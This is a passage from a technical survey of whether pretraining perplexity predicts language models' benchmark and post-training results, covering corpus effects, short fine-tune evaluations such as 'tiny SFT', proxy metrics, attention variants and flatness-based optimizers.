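Training data is a second source of mismatch. *On the Effect of Pretraining Corpora on In-context Learning* trained Korean models of 1.3 billion parameters on seven text collections and measured their perplexity on a mixture of all seven. The model trained on posts from online communities had a perplexity of 171, 24% lower than the 226 of a model trained on a small set of public datasets. But with four example questions in the prompt, the community-post model answered only 3% of questions about Wikipedia passages exactly right, while the public-dataset model answered 30%. Across all seven models, the model with lower perplexity did better on this test in 14 of 21 pairs. After light fine-tuning on a separate sentiment test, the community-post and public-dataset models scored within a point of each other, so part of the failure is more about learning from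 a prompt than from fine-tuning.

The choice of held-out text also affects which of these two models looks better. The community-post model has lower perplexity on online comments (596 against 1,086) but higher perplexity on news (108 against 84). Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, found the same problem in English models. On CoQA, a conversational question-answering test, models trained on the RedPajama corpus seemed to improve faster than models trained on C4 when loss was measured on C4 text, but the ranking reversed when loss was measured on programming languages. Comparing models trained on different data requires a shared validation text, and there is no neutral way to choose one.

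Lourie and colleagues also counted how often downstream scores follow pretraining loss in a regular way, using published results for base models given a few examples of each of 46 tasks. On 18 tasks (39%), the scores closely followed a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. On the other 28, the scores fell as loss improved, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, scattered widely or showed no trend.

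The count of 28 overstates the case against using perplexity to rank models. A task with a sudden jump counts as irregular because a straight line fits it badly, but models with lower loss still tend to score higher on it. The analysis also concerns predicting scores across model sizes, not choosing among models of one size. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, 200 checkpoints with 20 million to 1 billion parameters showed no trend between loss and score because their losses covered too small a range, but a second set of models with a wider range of losses did. Models of a single size usually cover an even narrower range than those 200 checkpoints.

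### The reply from defenders of pretraining loss

Defenders of loss accept much of this evidence but dispute its relevance. A researcher testing a new component normally keeps the data and objective fixed, so failures among models that differ in these do not show that perplexity fails for a small change within one recipe. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), two of whom worked on the 39% figure, now take this position. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, they argue that lower loss does not always mean greater capability, but that loss fully captures capability when the data stays the same.

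The main support is *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained a 417-million-parameter Llama-style Transformer and a 420-million-parameter Mamba model, which doesn't use attention. Including released models from several families, they studied more than 6,000 checkpoints. For each one they plotted the loss on general text against the loss on nine benchmarks, including HellaSwag, PIQA and WinoGrande. Changing the pretraining data moved the whole curve. Changing the architecture, tokenizer, model size, optimizer or learning rate had little effect on it, so two models with the same data and the same loss on general text had almost the same benchmark loss.

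Lourie and colleagues checked the claim on a design question that took the field years to settle: whether to put a transformer's normalization layers, which rescale the numbers passing through the network, before each main layer (pre-norm) or after it (post-norm). They trained models of both designs with 4 to 134 million parameters and many different settings. On several easy tests, including the school science questions of ARC-Easy, accuracy followed the same trend with loss for both designs. Pre-norm, which the field eventually adopted, reached a given loss more efficiently at most of the scales tested.

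They add that small comparisons often go wrong because researchers tune too little. In a random search, only 7.9% of settings for a 4-million-parameter model came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, against 28.1% for a 134-million-parameter model. A new component may therefore look better or worse because one of the two models had poor settings. Tuning both designs thoroughly and comparing their best results addresses this.

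This reply accounts well for the evidence on data, because the Korean models and the CoQA reversals both involve different pretraining corpora, and Lourie and colleagues agree that loss is unreliable when corpora differ. It accounts less well for MLP-Mixer, which was trained on the same data with the same recipe as the Transformers. Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested architectures that already work well as language models, so their finding may not extend to designs that change how tokens exchange information as drastically as the Mixer does.

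This argument is hardest to reconcile with the learning-rate pairs from Zeng and colleagues. Thorough tuning means trying many settings and keeping the one with the lowest loss. In 56 of those 67 pairs, that rule would have kept the variant that did worse on commonsense after SFT.

The two results measure different things, and both could be correct. Mayilvahanan and colleagues recorded the loss on correct answers without any fine-tuning, and that loss can fall without any change in accuracy. On ARC-Challenge, a harder set of science questions, their Mamba model's loss on the correct answers improved along the expected curve, but its accuracy never beat chance. They also fitted each curve to hundreds of checkpoints from throughout training. A departure from the curve that looks negligible over such a wide range of losses may be larger than the whole difference in loss between models trained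 at two learning rates. Lourie and colleagues measured accuracy, but only for base models. Neither team ran SFT on its models, so a change in learning rate or architecture could still alter how much a model gains from fine-tuning without altering the link between loss and base-model scores.

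## The case for judging a model after a short fine-tune

Both sides of the dispute over perplexity try to predict later results from measurements of a base model. A third view is that neither loss nor benchmark scores show how much post-training can improve a base model, so researchers should fine-tune each candidate briefly and compare the results. *Primitives and Paths* (2026), a paper on forecasting the effects of post-training, recommends more generally that checkpoints be evaluated by their post-training potential as well as their immediate accuracy.

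The case against judging a model by its loss rests on results like those of Zeng and colleagues. Base benchmark scores are open to a different objection, which is that a team can raise them in ways that do not help later. *No Second Run* (2026), by the team at SII and Xinxu AI that trained 801-30B-A3B, gives the example of adding SFT data to pretraining too early, which can raise scores at that stage but reduce what post-training could add.

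*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes how the developers chose a pretraining data mix. They pretrained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on each of several mixes, and the mix with the most SFT data had the highest average over 13 benchmarks at every checkpoint they evaluated. They also fitted formulas that predict each benchmark score from losses on ten validation sets and on the model's own answers. At 31.2 billion parameters, the formulas ranked the SFT-heavy mix last and a mix heavy in web text first, and the developers chose the web-heavy mix. Like the 801 team, they distrusted small-scale scores, but they used a larger set of losses instead of a short fine-tune.

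### A tiny SFT run at each checkpoint

801-30B-A3B is far larger than the models most researchers test on. This mixture-of-experts model has about 30 billion parameters but uses about 3 billion of them for any one token. The team had the resources for a single full pretraining run of 11.8 trillion tokens over three months, and needed to know during the run whether further training was worthwhile.

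They called their main test "tiny SFT". They fine-tuned a copy of each checkpoint on a fixed mix of 6.33 billion tokens: about 2 billion each of maths, science and code, and 0.33 billion of instruction following. They used one epoch for later checkpoints and two for earlier ones, which follow instructions less well. They then averaged each copy's scores on 13 benchmarks and compared the averages of copies trained for the same number of epochs.

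The table shows two stretches of the run in which base scores, averaged over a different set of 22 benchmarks, barely moved.

| Pretraining tokens | Epochs of tiny SFT | Base score | Score after tiny SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1 trillion | 2 | 60.96 | 65.34 |
| 5.3 trillion | 2 | 61.41 | 66.22 |
| 7.0 trillion | 2 | 60.76 | 66.83 |
| 8.1 trillion | 1 | 64.59 | 70.54 |
| 9.1 trillion | 1 | 65.26 | 71.86 |
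| 11.5 trillion | 1 | 65.21 | 72.93 |

In the first stretch, the base score fell slightly overall, while the score after SFT rose by 1.5 points. In the second, the base score rose by 0.6 points and the score after SFT by 2.4. A team watching only the base scores might have stopped training or changed a recipe that was still working.

Base scores also ranked the checkpoints differently from fine-tuned scores. The rank correlation between the two was 0.80 among 13 checkpoints that had two epochs of SFT and 0.44 among ten later checkpoints that had one.

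A further comparison of the published scores weakens the case for using tiny SFT to rank checkpoints. Sorting the checkpoints by training time gives almost the same order as sorting them by fine-tuned score, with a rank correlation of 0.96 in both groups. This is good evidence that the fine-tuned scores measured something real, since noise would not line up with training time. But a team that assumed more training is better would have ranked the checkpoints about as well without fine-tuning any of them. Pretraining loss, which usually falls throughout a run, might also have ranked them about as well. The 801 team compared tiny SFT only with base benchmark scores, so the experiment supports the third view's claim about those scores but does not test its claim about loss.

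The checkpoint with the most training is not always the best one to choose, however. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) used a small suite of toy tests to pick a checkpoint at 4.5 trillion tokens. After the same fine-tuning on maths, it scored 36.3% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 29.8% for the checkpoint at 4.9 trillion. The 4.5-trillion checkpoint also beat the final one.

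The 801 team has not yet run full post-training on its model, so it does not know whether tiny SFT ranks models the way full post-training would.

### Learning curves and several test formats

A single score after a short fine-tune can favor a model that starts well but improves slowly. The 801 team therefore also measures what it calls learning aptitude. It fine-tunes each base model on the same data from one domain, such as maths, and tests it at several points along the way. Scores tend to rise in a straight line against the logarithm of the amount of data, so the team fits

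$$s(N) = b + k\,\log_{10}\frac{N}{N_0}$$

Here N is the amount of fine-tuning data so far and N₀ is the amount at the first test. The intercept b is the score at that first test, and the slope k is the gain from each tenfold increase in data. The fit leaves out the score before any fine-tuning. To reach a target score s*, the model needs

$$N^{*} = N_0\cdot 10^{(s^{*}-b)/k}$$

Suppose model A scores 50 with the initial amount of data and gains 4 points for each tenfold increase (b = 50, k = 4), while model B scores 46 and gains 8 (b = 46, k = 8). A is ahead at first, the two are level at ten times the initial data, and B is ahead after that. To score 58, A needs 100 times the initial data and B needs about 32 times.

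Shen and colleagues fitted the same kind of line to their chess models. The 801 team has used its curves only to compare different models, and leaves checkpoint selection within one run to future work. The method also risks errors from extrapolation. If a researcher tests up to 30 times the initial data and the target is 100 times, the prediction depends on the line staying straight.

The team's third measurement needs no fine-tuning. A base model's score depends on the test format, which can be a comparison of answer probabilities, a few-shot prompt or the question alone. On HumanEval, a coding test, the format that gave the highest score changed during pretraining. The team therefore runs every available format and keeps the best result for each benchmark to estimate what the model can do in a suitable format.

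Taking the best of several scores tends to overestimate the true score. If three formats had the same true score and each measurement had an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1 point, the highest of the three would exceed the true score by 0.85 points on average. This bias largely cancels when two models take the same tests in the same formats, but it can distort the comparison when one model has been tested in more formats than the other.

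### Substitutes that skip the fine-tuning

Some researchers try to predict post-training results with a signal that takes less compute than SFT. Zeng and colleagues found that choosing by perplexity gave the wrong variant more often than the right one, then tried several other signals. These included perplexity on span corruption instead of next-word prediction, and the base model's few-shot score, on the theory that learning from a prompt resembles learning from fine-tuning. On commonsense tasks, the best single signal was wrong for 31.3% of pairs. They also trained a classifier to predict from all these signals which of two models would do better after SFT, and it was still wrong for about a quarter of pairs.

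Some of this success may be specific to the 50 variants. Several of them had trained on span corruption, so a low span-corruption perplexity partly identifies which variants used a mixed objective. The signal could be weaker among candidates that all trained on next-word prediction. The classifier also learns from pairs whose SFT results are already known, so a team must fine-tune many models before it can use the classifier in place of fine-tuning.

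In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) have a model read an expert's solution to a problem, written by a person or a stronger model. A model that cannot solve the problem may still give high probability to the right steps when it reads them. At each token they record ten quantities, including how uncertain the model is and whether the expert's token is among its five most likely guesses. They then average each quantity in eight ways, some giving more weight to rare tokens and others to tokens where the model is unsure. This produces 80 statistics from a single pass through the text.

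In their first test, Patel and colleagues fitted a ranking formula to these statistics and applied it to held-out benchmarks. Its rankings of 18 reasoning models, which had 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, had an average rank correlation of 0.81 with the benchmark results, compared with 0.36 for loss on general web text. Loss was at a disadvantage because all 18 models had been through post-training, which tends to worsen predictions of general text. The best single statistic, chosen without looking at the held-out benchmarks, reached 0.54, so most of the improvement over loss came from combining several statistics.

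The second test is closer to the everyday problem of choosing pretraining data. It used 25 text collections, on each of which other researchers had trained models of 4 to 90 million parameters and one of 1 billion. The small models were used to predict how the 1-billion-parameter models would rank. One statistic was the share of expert tokens that were among a small model's top five guesses, with common tokens weighted more heavily. It put over 85% of pairs of large models in the right order, using small models that took about a hundred-thousandth as much compute as the large ones. Ranking the collections by the small models' benchmark accuracy needed about 10,000 times as much compute to do as well.

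The 85% figure is probably optimistic, because Patel and colleagues picked the best of their 80 statistics after seeing the results, and a different one did best in each experiment. More importantly for the third view, the experiment predicted the accuracy of base models on multiple-choice tests and had no SFT stage, so it gives no direct evidence about headroom. It does show that token statistics from very small models can rank training data for a larger base model.

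*Before They Can Solve* (2026) applies a similar idea to coding agents. It measures, in bits per byte, how well a base model predicts the decisive actions in recorded coding sessions. Across ten large base models, one version of the probe had a rank correlation of 0.96 with the post-trained models' scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. But the models differ greatly in size, which makes a high correlation easier to get.

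Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, propose a quantity that depends on the model's parameters and not on its predictions of a text. They add a small random number to every parameter, test the altered model on a task, and repeat this many times. The solution density is the share of these random changes that improve the score by at least a margin m:

$$\delta(m) = \mathbb{P}_{\epsilon\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)}\big[s(\theta+\epsilon)\ge s(\theta)+m\big]$$

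Here θ is the model's parameters, s its score, ε the random change and σ the size of that change, which Gan and Isola set at 0.001. If density is high, many better versions of the model lie close by, so fine-tuning should find one easily. Among the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models, density rose steadily from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. In the larger models it was high enough that trying thousands of random changes and taking a majority vote among the best 50 on each answer often matched standard reinforcement learning.

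Density, the share of random changes that help, is a poor measure for small models because it is so low in them. If one random change in 1,000 helps, a researcher who tries 1,000 changes has a 37% chance of finding none that help. Distinguishing a density of 0.1% from one of 0.2% would take many thousands of tests per candidate.

A low density can also mean either that a model is far from good solutions or that it already has one. Gan and Isola showed both cases with a small network that learns to continue curves. Without pretraining, random changes hardly ever helped. After pretraining only on straight lines, the network already continued straight lines almost perfectly, so random changes had nothing left to improve. Density was useful only after pretraining on many kinds of curve. Their main experiments relate density to model size, which leaves open whether density can be used to pick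 the better of two models of the same size.

*What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) more directly compares adapting a model with reading signals from it, though on individual problems instead of whole models. It uses two starting models of 1.5 billion parameters and maths problems that they solve in at most 10% of attempts. The aim is to predict which problems a model will solve more often after post-training. Models that had already been post-trained were better predictors than signals from the starting model, such as its success rate on the problem or the probability it gave to a correct solution.

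### What a short fine-tune costs and misses

Tiny SFT takes a modest amount of training compute. The 801 team's 23 comparisons used 36 epochs in total, or about 228 billion tokens, equal to 2% of the tokens in the pretraining run. The share is larger in small experiments. For a model pretrained on 100 billion tokens, as in the data tests for Olmo 3, one epoch of the same mix would add about 6%. Generating and grading benchmark answers takes additional compute.

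If each pairwise comparison has a 25% error rate, the chance of picking the wrong model grows with the number of candidates. Suppose a researcher compares four models in a knockout and the errors are independent. The best model must win two rounds, so it is chosen only 56% of the time, against 25% for a random pick. With eight models, it is chosen 42% of the time.

Scores after fine-tuning are also noisy. The 801 team did not repeat its SFT runs with different random seeds and advises caution over small gaps between adjacent checkpoints. Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, measured how much a score depends on when fine-tuning stops. In 75 SFT runs on models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, the best and worst checkpoints of a run typically differed by 3.5 points, more than either gain in the 801 table. Those were individual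 runs on small datasets, and an average over 13 benchmarks should vary less.

Chang and colleagues also tested ways of choosing among those checkpoints. Keeping the one with the lowest validation loss gave results 0.76 points worse than keeping the last one, and 0.96 points worse in a separate set of commonsense runs. Choosing by the accuracy of written answers was not clearly better than keeping the last one. The simplest defensible rule for comparing base models is therefore to fix the amount of fine-tuning in advance and score the final checkpoint.

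The choice of fine-tuning data matters more. About 95% of the 801 mix is maths, science and code, so it measures headroom for those subjects and may reveal little about commonsense or conversation. Wang and Heckel's results with different SFT datasets also suggest that the choice matters. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) took checkpoints from different stages of pretraining and fine-tuned them on two chat datasets, Anthropic-HH and Alpaca. It found that the longer a model had been pretrained, the more its behavior depended on which dataset was used. The choice may therefore affect a comparison of two well-trained models more than a comparison of two weak ones.

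Some of the gain from SFT can also come from learning the answer format. In one of the two 1.5-billion-parameter models in *What Will Post-Training Fix?*, part of the gain came from learning to finish with a final answer in the expected form. A short fine-tune is useful partly because it teaches every candidate this format before the test, but the resulting gain may not all be new ability.

A further objection is that SFT is only the first stage after pretraining, so a short SFT run can miss differences that appear later. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) made six copies of one partly pretrained model and trained each on a different final 500 million tokens, at most 1% of the earlier pretraining data. After identical SFT, the six scored within about one point of each other on instruction following, refusals and general capability. Identical further training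 then produced very different results, both with preference optimization, which trains directly on pairs of better and worse responses, and with reinforcement learning on checkable tasks.

Aphale and Liu, in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, found that checkpoints with higher SFT scores did worse after reinforcement learning. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter coding model for between 1.0 and 5.8 epochs, then ran the same reinforcement learning from each stopping point. The best pass@10, the chance that at least one of ten attempts is correct, fell from 0.81 for the shortest SFT to 0.48 for the longest.

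Their explanation uses the algorithm's learning signal. The algorithm samples a group of g answers to a problem, gives each a reward of 1 or 0, and learns from how far each reward lies from the group's average. If the model solves the problem with probability p, the variance of that difference is

$$p(1-p)\,\frac{g-1}{g}$$

If a model answers a problem eight times and succeeds with probability 0.5 each time, the variance of its rewards averages 0.22. At a success probability of 0.02, the variance averages 0.017, which gives the reinforcement learning algorithm very little to learn from. Long SFT makes a model's answers more alike, so fewer groups of answers contain both successes and failures. Keeping SFT short, as tiny SFT does, reduces this problem. If the final product will go through reinforcement learning, the safest test is to add a short run of that too, though this takes more compute.

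### Trials below 1 billion parameters

The 801 team developed its procedures on models of around 30 billion parameters, and Zeng and colleagues developed their substitutes on models of 1 billion. Token statistics have the most direct support below 1 billion parameters, from Patel and colleagues' models of 4 to 90 million parameters, but that work did not include fine-tuning. The solution density method worked worst on the smallest model tested, which has 0.5 billion parameters.

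Fine-tuning each candidate in the same way is easier to apply to small models. *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity* (2026) compares two versions of SmolLM, a 135-million-parameter model. One was trained on an abstract task called STACK before any natural language, and the other started language training from random parameters. At matched points in language pretraining, the researchers fine-tuned a copy of each on questions that require combining several facts. The version that began with STACK scored higher at every point, even after billions of tokens of ordinary text. Because they repeated the comparison throughout the run, the result is unlikely to depend on one lucky checkpoint.

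*Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* tests a change to the pretraining optimizer that makes a model settle where small changes to its parameters raise its loss only slightly. Across models of 20 to 150 million parameters, this consistently improved results after post-training on five datasets. An earlier version of the work reports better results even when pretraining loss was the same or worse, so a researcher who compared these optimizers by perplexity alone could have rejected the better one.

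## How nearly equal perplexity can hide large differences in scores

Two models can reach almost the same perplexity while predicting different tokens well. They can also make the same predictions and still differ in their internal representations, which later training builds on.

### What the average leaves out

Because pretraining loss is an average, a group of tokens that makes up a share f of the text has a weight of only f in the result. If models A and B differ only on that group, the gap between their losses is

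$$L_B - L_A = f\,\ln\frac{p_A}{p_B}$$

where p_A and p_B are the typical (geometric mean) probabilities that the two models give to the correct tokens in the group.

Suppose that 0.5% of the tokens in a text are names that a reader can work out only by looking back through the passage. Model A gives the correct name a probability of 80%. Model B splits the same 80% evenly among the names of eight characters, including the correct one, so each gets 10%. The models predict all other tokens equally well.

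| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct name | 80% | 10% |
| Loss on the names | 0.22 | 2.30 |
| Loss on all other tokens | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| Average loss | 2.489 | 2.499 |
| Perplexity | 12.04 | 12.17 |
| Accuracy on a test of such names | 100% | 12.5% |

Model B has lost the skill almost completely, but its loss is only 0.010 nats higher and its perplexity 1% higher. If B gave the correct token about 1% more probability everywhere else (for example, 10.1% instead of 10.0%), the two perplexities would be equal.

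*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) proves an extreme version of this for Transformers that copy strings of zeros and ones. If a model can confidently copy one string at any length, then at long enough lengths there is another string that it copies wrongly with almost the same loss. The paper illustrates this with a string of zeros and a string of zeros that ends in a one. Suppose a model gets only the last digit wrong, giving the correct digit a probability of 0.1%. In a string of 1,000 digits, this error adds 6.9 nats to the total loss but only 0.007 to the average. The proof does not show that such strings are common in ordinary text.

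Perplexity can also mislead on a single kind of token, because it depends on a model's confidence as well as its accuracy. Suppose a model chooses between two answers, is right a share a of the time, and always gives its choice a probability of c. Its loss is

$$L = -a\ln c - (1-a)\ln(1-c)$$

A model that is right 80% of the time and 80% confident has a loss of 0.50. One that is right 85% of the time and 99% confident has a loss of 0.70, because each of its mistakes has a loss of 4.6 nats. At that confidence, it would need an accuracy of about 89% to match the first model's loss. When Veličković and colleagues followed a small model through training, the less accurate checkpoint had the lower perplexity mainly on test data that differed from the training data.

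### Changes to attention at 1.2 billion parameters

The largest gap of this kind at a small scale appears in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026). The paper compares a standard Transformer with 1.2 billion parameters with 19 published modifications of it, for 20 designs in total. Ten of the modifications change attention, four change the connections between layers, three change the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, and two change normalization.

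Zhao and colleagues trained each model on about 23 billion tokens in the same order, with the same tokenizer and optimizer settings, which they did not tune for individual designs. They measured each model's loss on held-out text from the training corpus and its average accuracy on 12 benchmarks, including HellaSwag, PIQA and WinoGrande. These were base models, so the results do not show whether supervised fine-tuning would have closed the gaps.

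Fifteen of the 19 changes moved the average score by less than one point. The table shows the six models for which Zhao and colleagues report both loss and score, with the loss converted to perplexity.

| Model | What it changes | Loss | Perplexity | Change in perplexity | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QK-Norm | Rescales the vectors that attention compares | 2.477 | 11.91 | −1.2% | 48.8 |
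| Softpick | Sets below-average attention weights to zero | 2.481 | 11.96 | −0.8% | 49.2 |
| Baseline | Nothing | 2.489 | 12.05 | | 48.3 |
| Sigmoid attention | Computes each attention weight separately | 2.547 | 12.77 | +6.0% | 32.2 |
| SSMax | Rescales attention scores according to text length | 2.563 | 12.97 | +7.7% | 42.1 |
| AttnRes | Mixes the outputs of earlier layers by learned weights | 2.817 | 16.72 | +39% | 42.2 |

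Zhao and colleagues describe the sigmoid model's loss as only 2.4% above the baseline's, but its perplexity is 6% higher, so the two models are less evenly matched than the loss figure makes them seem. That 6% gap is five times the gap between the baseline and QK-Norm, the best model by perplexity.

In Zhao and colleagues' table, both models with lower loss than the baseline score higher, and all three with higher loss score lower. Perplexity would therefore have correctly predicted whether each of the five changes beat the baseline. The table only partly supports their argument that a ranking by loss alone would miss the failures of sigmoid attention and SSMax.

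Perplexity did not predict how much worse the models would score. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) found that a difference of 0.05 in loss between 150-million-parameter models went with only 1 to 2 points of average accuracy on five multiple-choice tests. By this rough guide, sigmoid attention should have dropped 1 to 2 points, but it dropped 16. SSMax should have dropped at most 3 points, but it dropped 6. AttnRes should have dropped 7 to 13 points and dropped 6, so its poor score is no surprise given its loss. The guide comes from smaller models and different tests, but that is unlikely to explain a gap as large as sigmoid attention's.

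Perplexity also ranks the failures in the wrong order. SSMax has a higher loss than sigmoid attention but scores 10 points better, and AttnRes scores as well as SSMax despite having 29% higher perplexity.

The size of a drop in accuracy matters when the change that causes it has other benefits. Sigmoid attention is attractive partly because it is faster. Ramapuram, Danieli and colleagues (2024), in *Theory, Analysis, and Best Practices for Sigmoid Self-Attention*, measured a speed-up of about 8% when running a complete model. A team might accept a 6% rise in perplexity for that speed without expecting to lose 16 points of accuracy.

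### Why diffuse attention could cost one skill

Attention scores each earlier token for relevance, turns the scores into weights, and sums the tokens' information in proportion to those weights. Softmax, the standard method, makes the weights sum to one. If one token scores much higher than the rest, it gets nearly all the weight, so the model can in effect look up a single earlier token. Sigmoid attention computes each weight independently, so a high weight on one token does not lower the others.

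Zhao and colleagues propose that the sigmoid model spreads its attention too widely to pick out one word. Their main evidence is the models' scores on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, which usually depends on something said much earlier. The baseline gets 42% of these words right, and the sigmoid model gets almost none. Ordinary text contains few such words, so a model could fail at them and still have a reasonable perplexity, as in the example of the eight names.

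Softpick fits this account. Its weights don't sum to one either, but it keeps the highest weights and removes only the low ones, and it had the best average score of all the models. Differential attention, which subtracts one set of softmax weights from another, fits less well because it can still produce sharp peaks, yet it scored half a point below the baseline. Zhao and colleagues conclude that softmax alone is not enough to keep attention useful.

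Their sigmoid formula may be a more specific cause. Ramapuram and colleagues subtract the logarithm of the text length from each score before applying the sigmoid function. In a text of 1,024 tokens, a token with a neutral score of zero then gets a weight of about 0.001, and a token with a very high score gets a weight near 1. Zhao and colleagues instead divide every weight by the text length and start with an offset of zero. A neutral token gets 0.0005 and no token can get more than 0.001, so at the start of training the most relevant token has at most twice the weight of a neutral one. Training can adjust the offset and later layers can amplify small differences, but the model has more to learn before it can focus on one token.

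Other results also suggest that the problem comes from this version of sigmoid attention and its training recipe. Ramapuram and colleagues found that their version matched softmax in language modeling. *Sigmoid Self-Attention has Lower Sample Complexity than Softmax Self-Attention* (2025) reports that a 1-billion-parameter model with sigmoid attention matched or beat its softmax counterpart on most tests in a set that included HellaSwag, PIQA and WinoGrande. The set did not include LAMBADA, so the paper's results don't show whether sigmoid attention is weak at looking up words.

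Perplexity can be a good guide to such tests when models share the same kind of attention. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) compared models of several sizes trained with different ways of stretching a limited dataset. The models' average accuracy on five tests, including LAMBADA, followed a single curve when plotted against held-out loss. If Zhao and colleagues are right, changing attention breaks this link because it changes which tokens a model can predict, while the data methods left those tokens roughly the same.

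### Reported drops that do not add up

The explanation based on LAMBADA has a problem, because the losses Zhao and colleagues describe for individual tests are too small to produce the averages they report. All figures in the table are percentage points.

| Model | Drops described for each test | Average drop these imply | Average drop reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid attention | About 42 on LAMBADA, 3 to 8 on each of the other 11 | 6 to 11 | 16.1 |
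| SSMax | 1.4 to 2.5 on nearly every test | About 2.5 at most | 6.2 |

To lose 16.1 points on average, the sigmoid model would have to lose an average of about 14 points on the 11 tests other than LAMBADA. For SSMax, one unusually bad test could in principle make up the difference, but the model would have to lose about 47 points on it, and Zhao and colleagues say that no single test stands out.

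The sigmoid model's average of 32.2% is inconsistent with its drops on individual benchmarks. Random guessing on the 12 benchmarks would average about 31%, counting LAMBADA as zero and TruthfulQA, which has no simple chance level, at the baseline's 39%. If the 32.2% average is right, the model is close to guessing on everything, and the loss of one skill cannot be the main explanation. If the individual drops are right, the true average is between 37% and 42%, and the failure is much smaller than the 32.2% average would imply.

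The low average does not look like an accident of one run, since the sigmoid model lost 18 points when Zhao and colleagues retrained it at 3 billion parameters. But it would be surprising for a model with a perplexity only 6% above the baseline's to score near chance on PIQA and HellaSwag.

One possible cause is the length of the test texts. Zhao and colleagues measured loss on blocks of 1,024 tokens, the length they used in training, but most benchmark questions are far shorter. Their formula divides each attention weight by the text length. If the code used each question's actual length, the weights in a 64-token question could be 16 times as large as any in training, which could damage every benchmark score without affecting the measured loss. SSMax also depends on text length, though less strongly. Measuring the loss again on short texts would test this explanation, which Zhao and colleagues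 do not discuss. If it is correct, perplexity still failed to reveal a large failure in the sigmoid model, but because of the choice of held-out text rather than a rare group of tokens.

### Equal loss with different internal solutions

Models can also differ after later training even if they make the same predictions on every token. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* with artificial text from sources such as a random grammar. They built the sources, so they could calculate the lowest loss any model could reach, and they trained until the models' loss was very close to it. The models learned to fill in a hidden word from the words on both sides, rather than to predict the next word.

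The researchers measured what the models had learned by training a simple classifier to identify hidden grammatical symbols from each model's internal representations. They compared a normally trained 235-million-parameter Transformer with one trained using an extra objective designed to make its representations less useful without raising the loss. They also included an imaginary "look-up table" model that represents a sentence as just the list of correct probabilities.

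| Model | Pretraining loss | Accuracy on task A | Accuracy on task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Training designed to harm later use | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Look-up table | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The look-up table has the lowest possible loss and the worst accuracy, so good predictions do not guarantee representations that another task can use. Liu and colleagues also found that accuracy kept rising when they continued training after the loss had stopped falling, and that larger models did better than smaller ones with almost the same loss. On the grammar data, the difference was 6.9 points.

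Flatness, meaning how little the loss rises when the parameters change slightly, best separated these models. Liu and colleagues measured it by summing the curvature of the loss in every parameter direction, so a lower total means a flatter solution. The total was 8.0 for the normal model and 19.3 for the deliberately harmed one, and the normal model was 5.5 points more accurate on a third task. They also proved that, once training has reached the lowest possible loss, random variation between small batches of data tends to move the model toward flatter solutions. This would explain why training beyond that point still helped.

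A small example shows why flatness might accompany useful representations. Liu and colleagues analyzed models that restore a hidden bracket in a string of matching brackets. One solution counts how many more brackets have opened than closed, using two neurons, only one of which is active at a time. Another memorizes the answers through many random neurons whose outputs partly cancel. Both restore every bracket correctly, but a small change to the second solution's parameters upsets the cancellation, so it is less flat. For this case, Liu and colleagues proved that the flattest solution very probably transfers perfectly to a new task, counting the imbalance in arbitrary strings of brackets.

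Flatness also has a more direct effect on fine-tuning, because fine-tuning changes the parameters. If it moves them by Δ, the loss on general text rises by roughly

$$\tfrac12\,\Delta^{\top} H\,\Delta$$

where H is the matrix of the loss's curvatures. A flatter model therefore loses less of its general ability for the same change. In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, 60-million-parameter models trained to find flat solutions forgot less during fine-tuning than models with the same pretraining loss trained with AdamW, the standard optimizer.

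Liu and colleagues' experiments show that equal loss can hide a large difference, but they don't show that this is common. Models of real text stay well above the lowest possible loss, and the largest gap between two trained models of the same size came from training designed to produce a gap.

### Nexus, an optimizer for better results at the same loss

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Nexus*, tried to produce such a difference on purpose in next-word models, this time to improve later scores. Pretraining data mixes web text, code, maths and other sources, and each source has its own best parameter settings. Two models can have the same average loss while one sits close to the best settings for every source and the other sits far from them. Under simplified assumptions, Chen and colleagues proved that the expected loss on a new task is

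$$L_{\text{new}} = L_{\text{train}} + \frac{a}{K}\,\sigma^2$$

where K is the number of sources, a is the curvature of the loss and σ² measures how far apart the sources' best settings are. At equal training loss, the model whose sources agree more should do better on a task it has not seen. The proof assumes that the new task resembles the training sources, as if drawn from the same pool.

Nexus encourages this agreement by changing how training combines data. Standard training computes the gradient (the direction that lowers the loss fastest) for several small batches, averages these gradients and takes one step. Nexus works as follows:

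1. It makes a temporary copy of the model.
2. It moves the copy a small fixed distance after each batch, so that each gradient depends on the steps before it.
3. It measures how far the copy has moved in total and passes that movement to the normal optimizer as if it were the gradient.
4. It resets the copy to match the updated model.

On average, this procedure minimizes

$$\gamma\sum_i L_i \;-\; \gamma^2\,\frac{K-1}{4K}\sum_{i\neq j}\cos\big(\nabla L_i,\nabla L_j\big)$$

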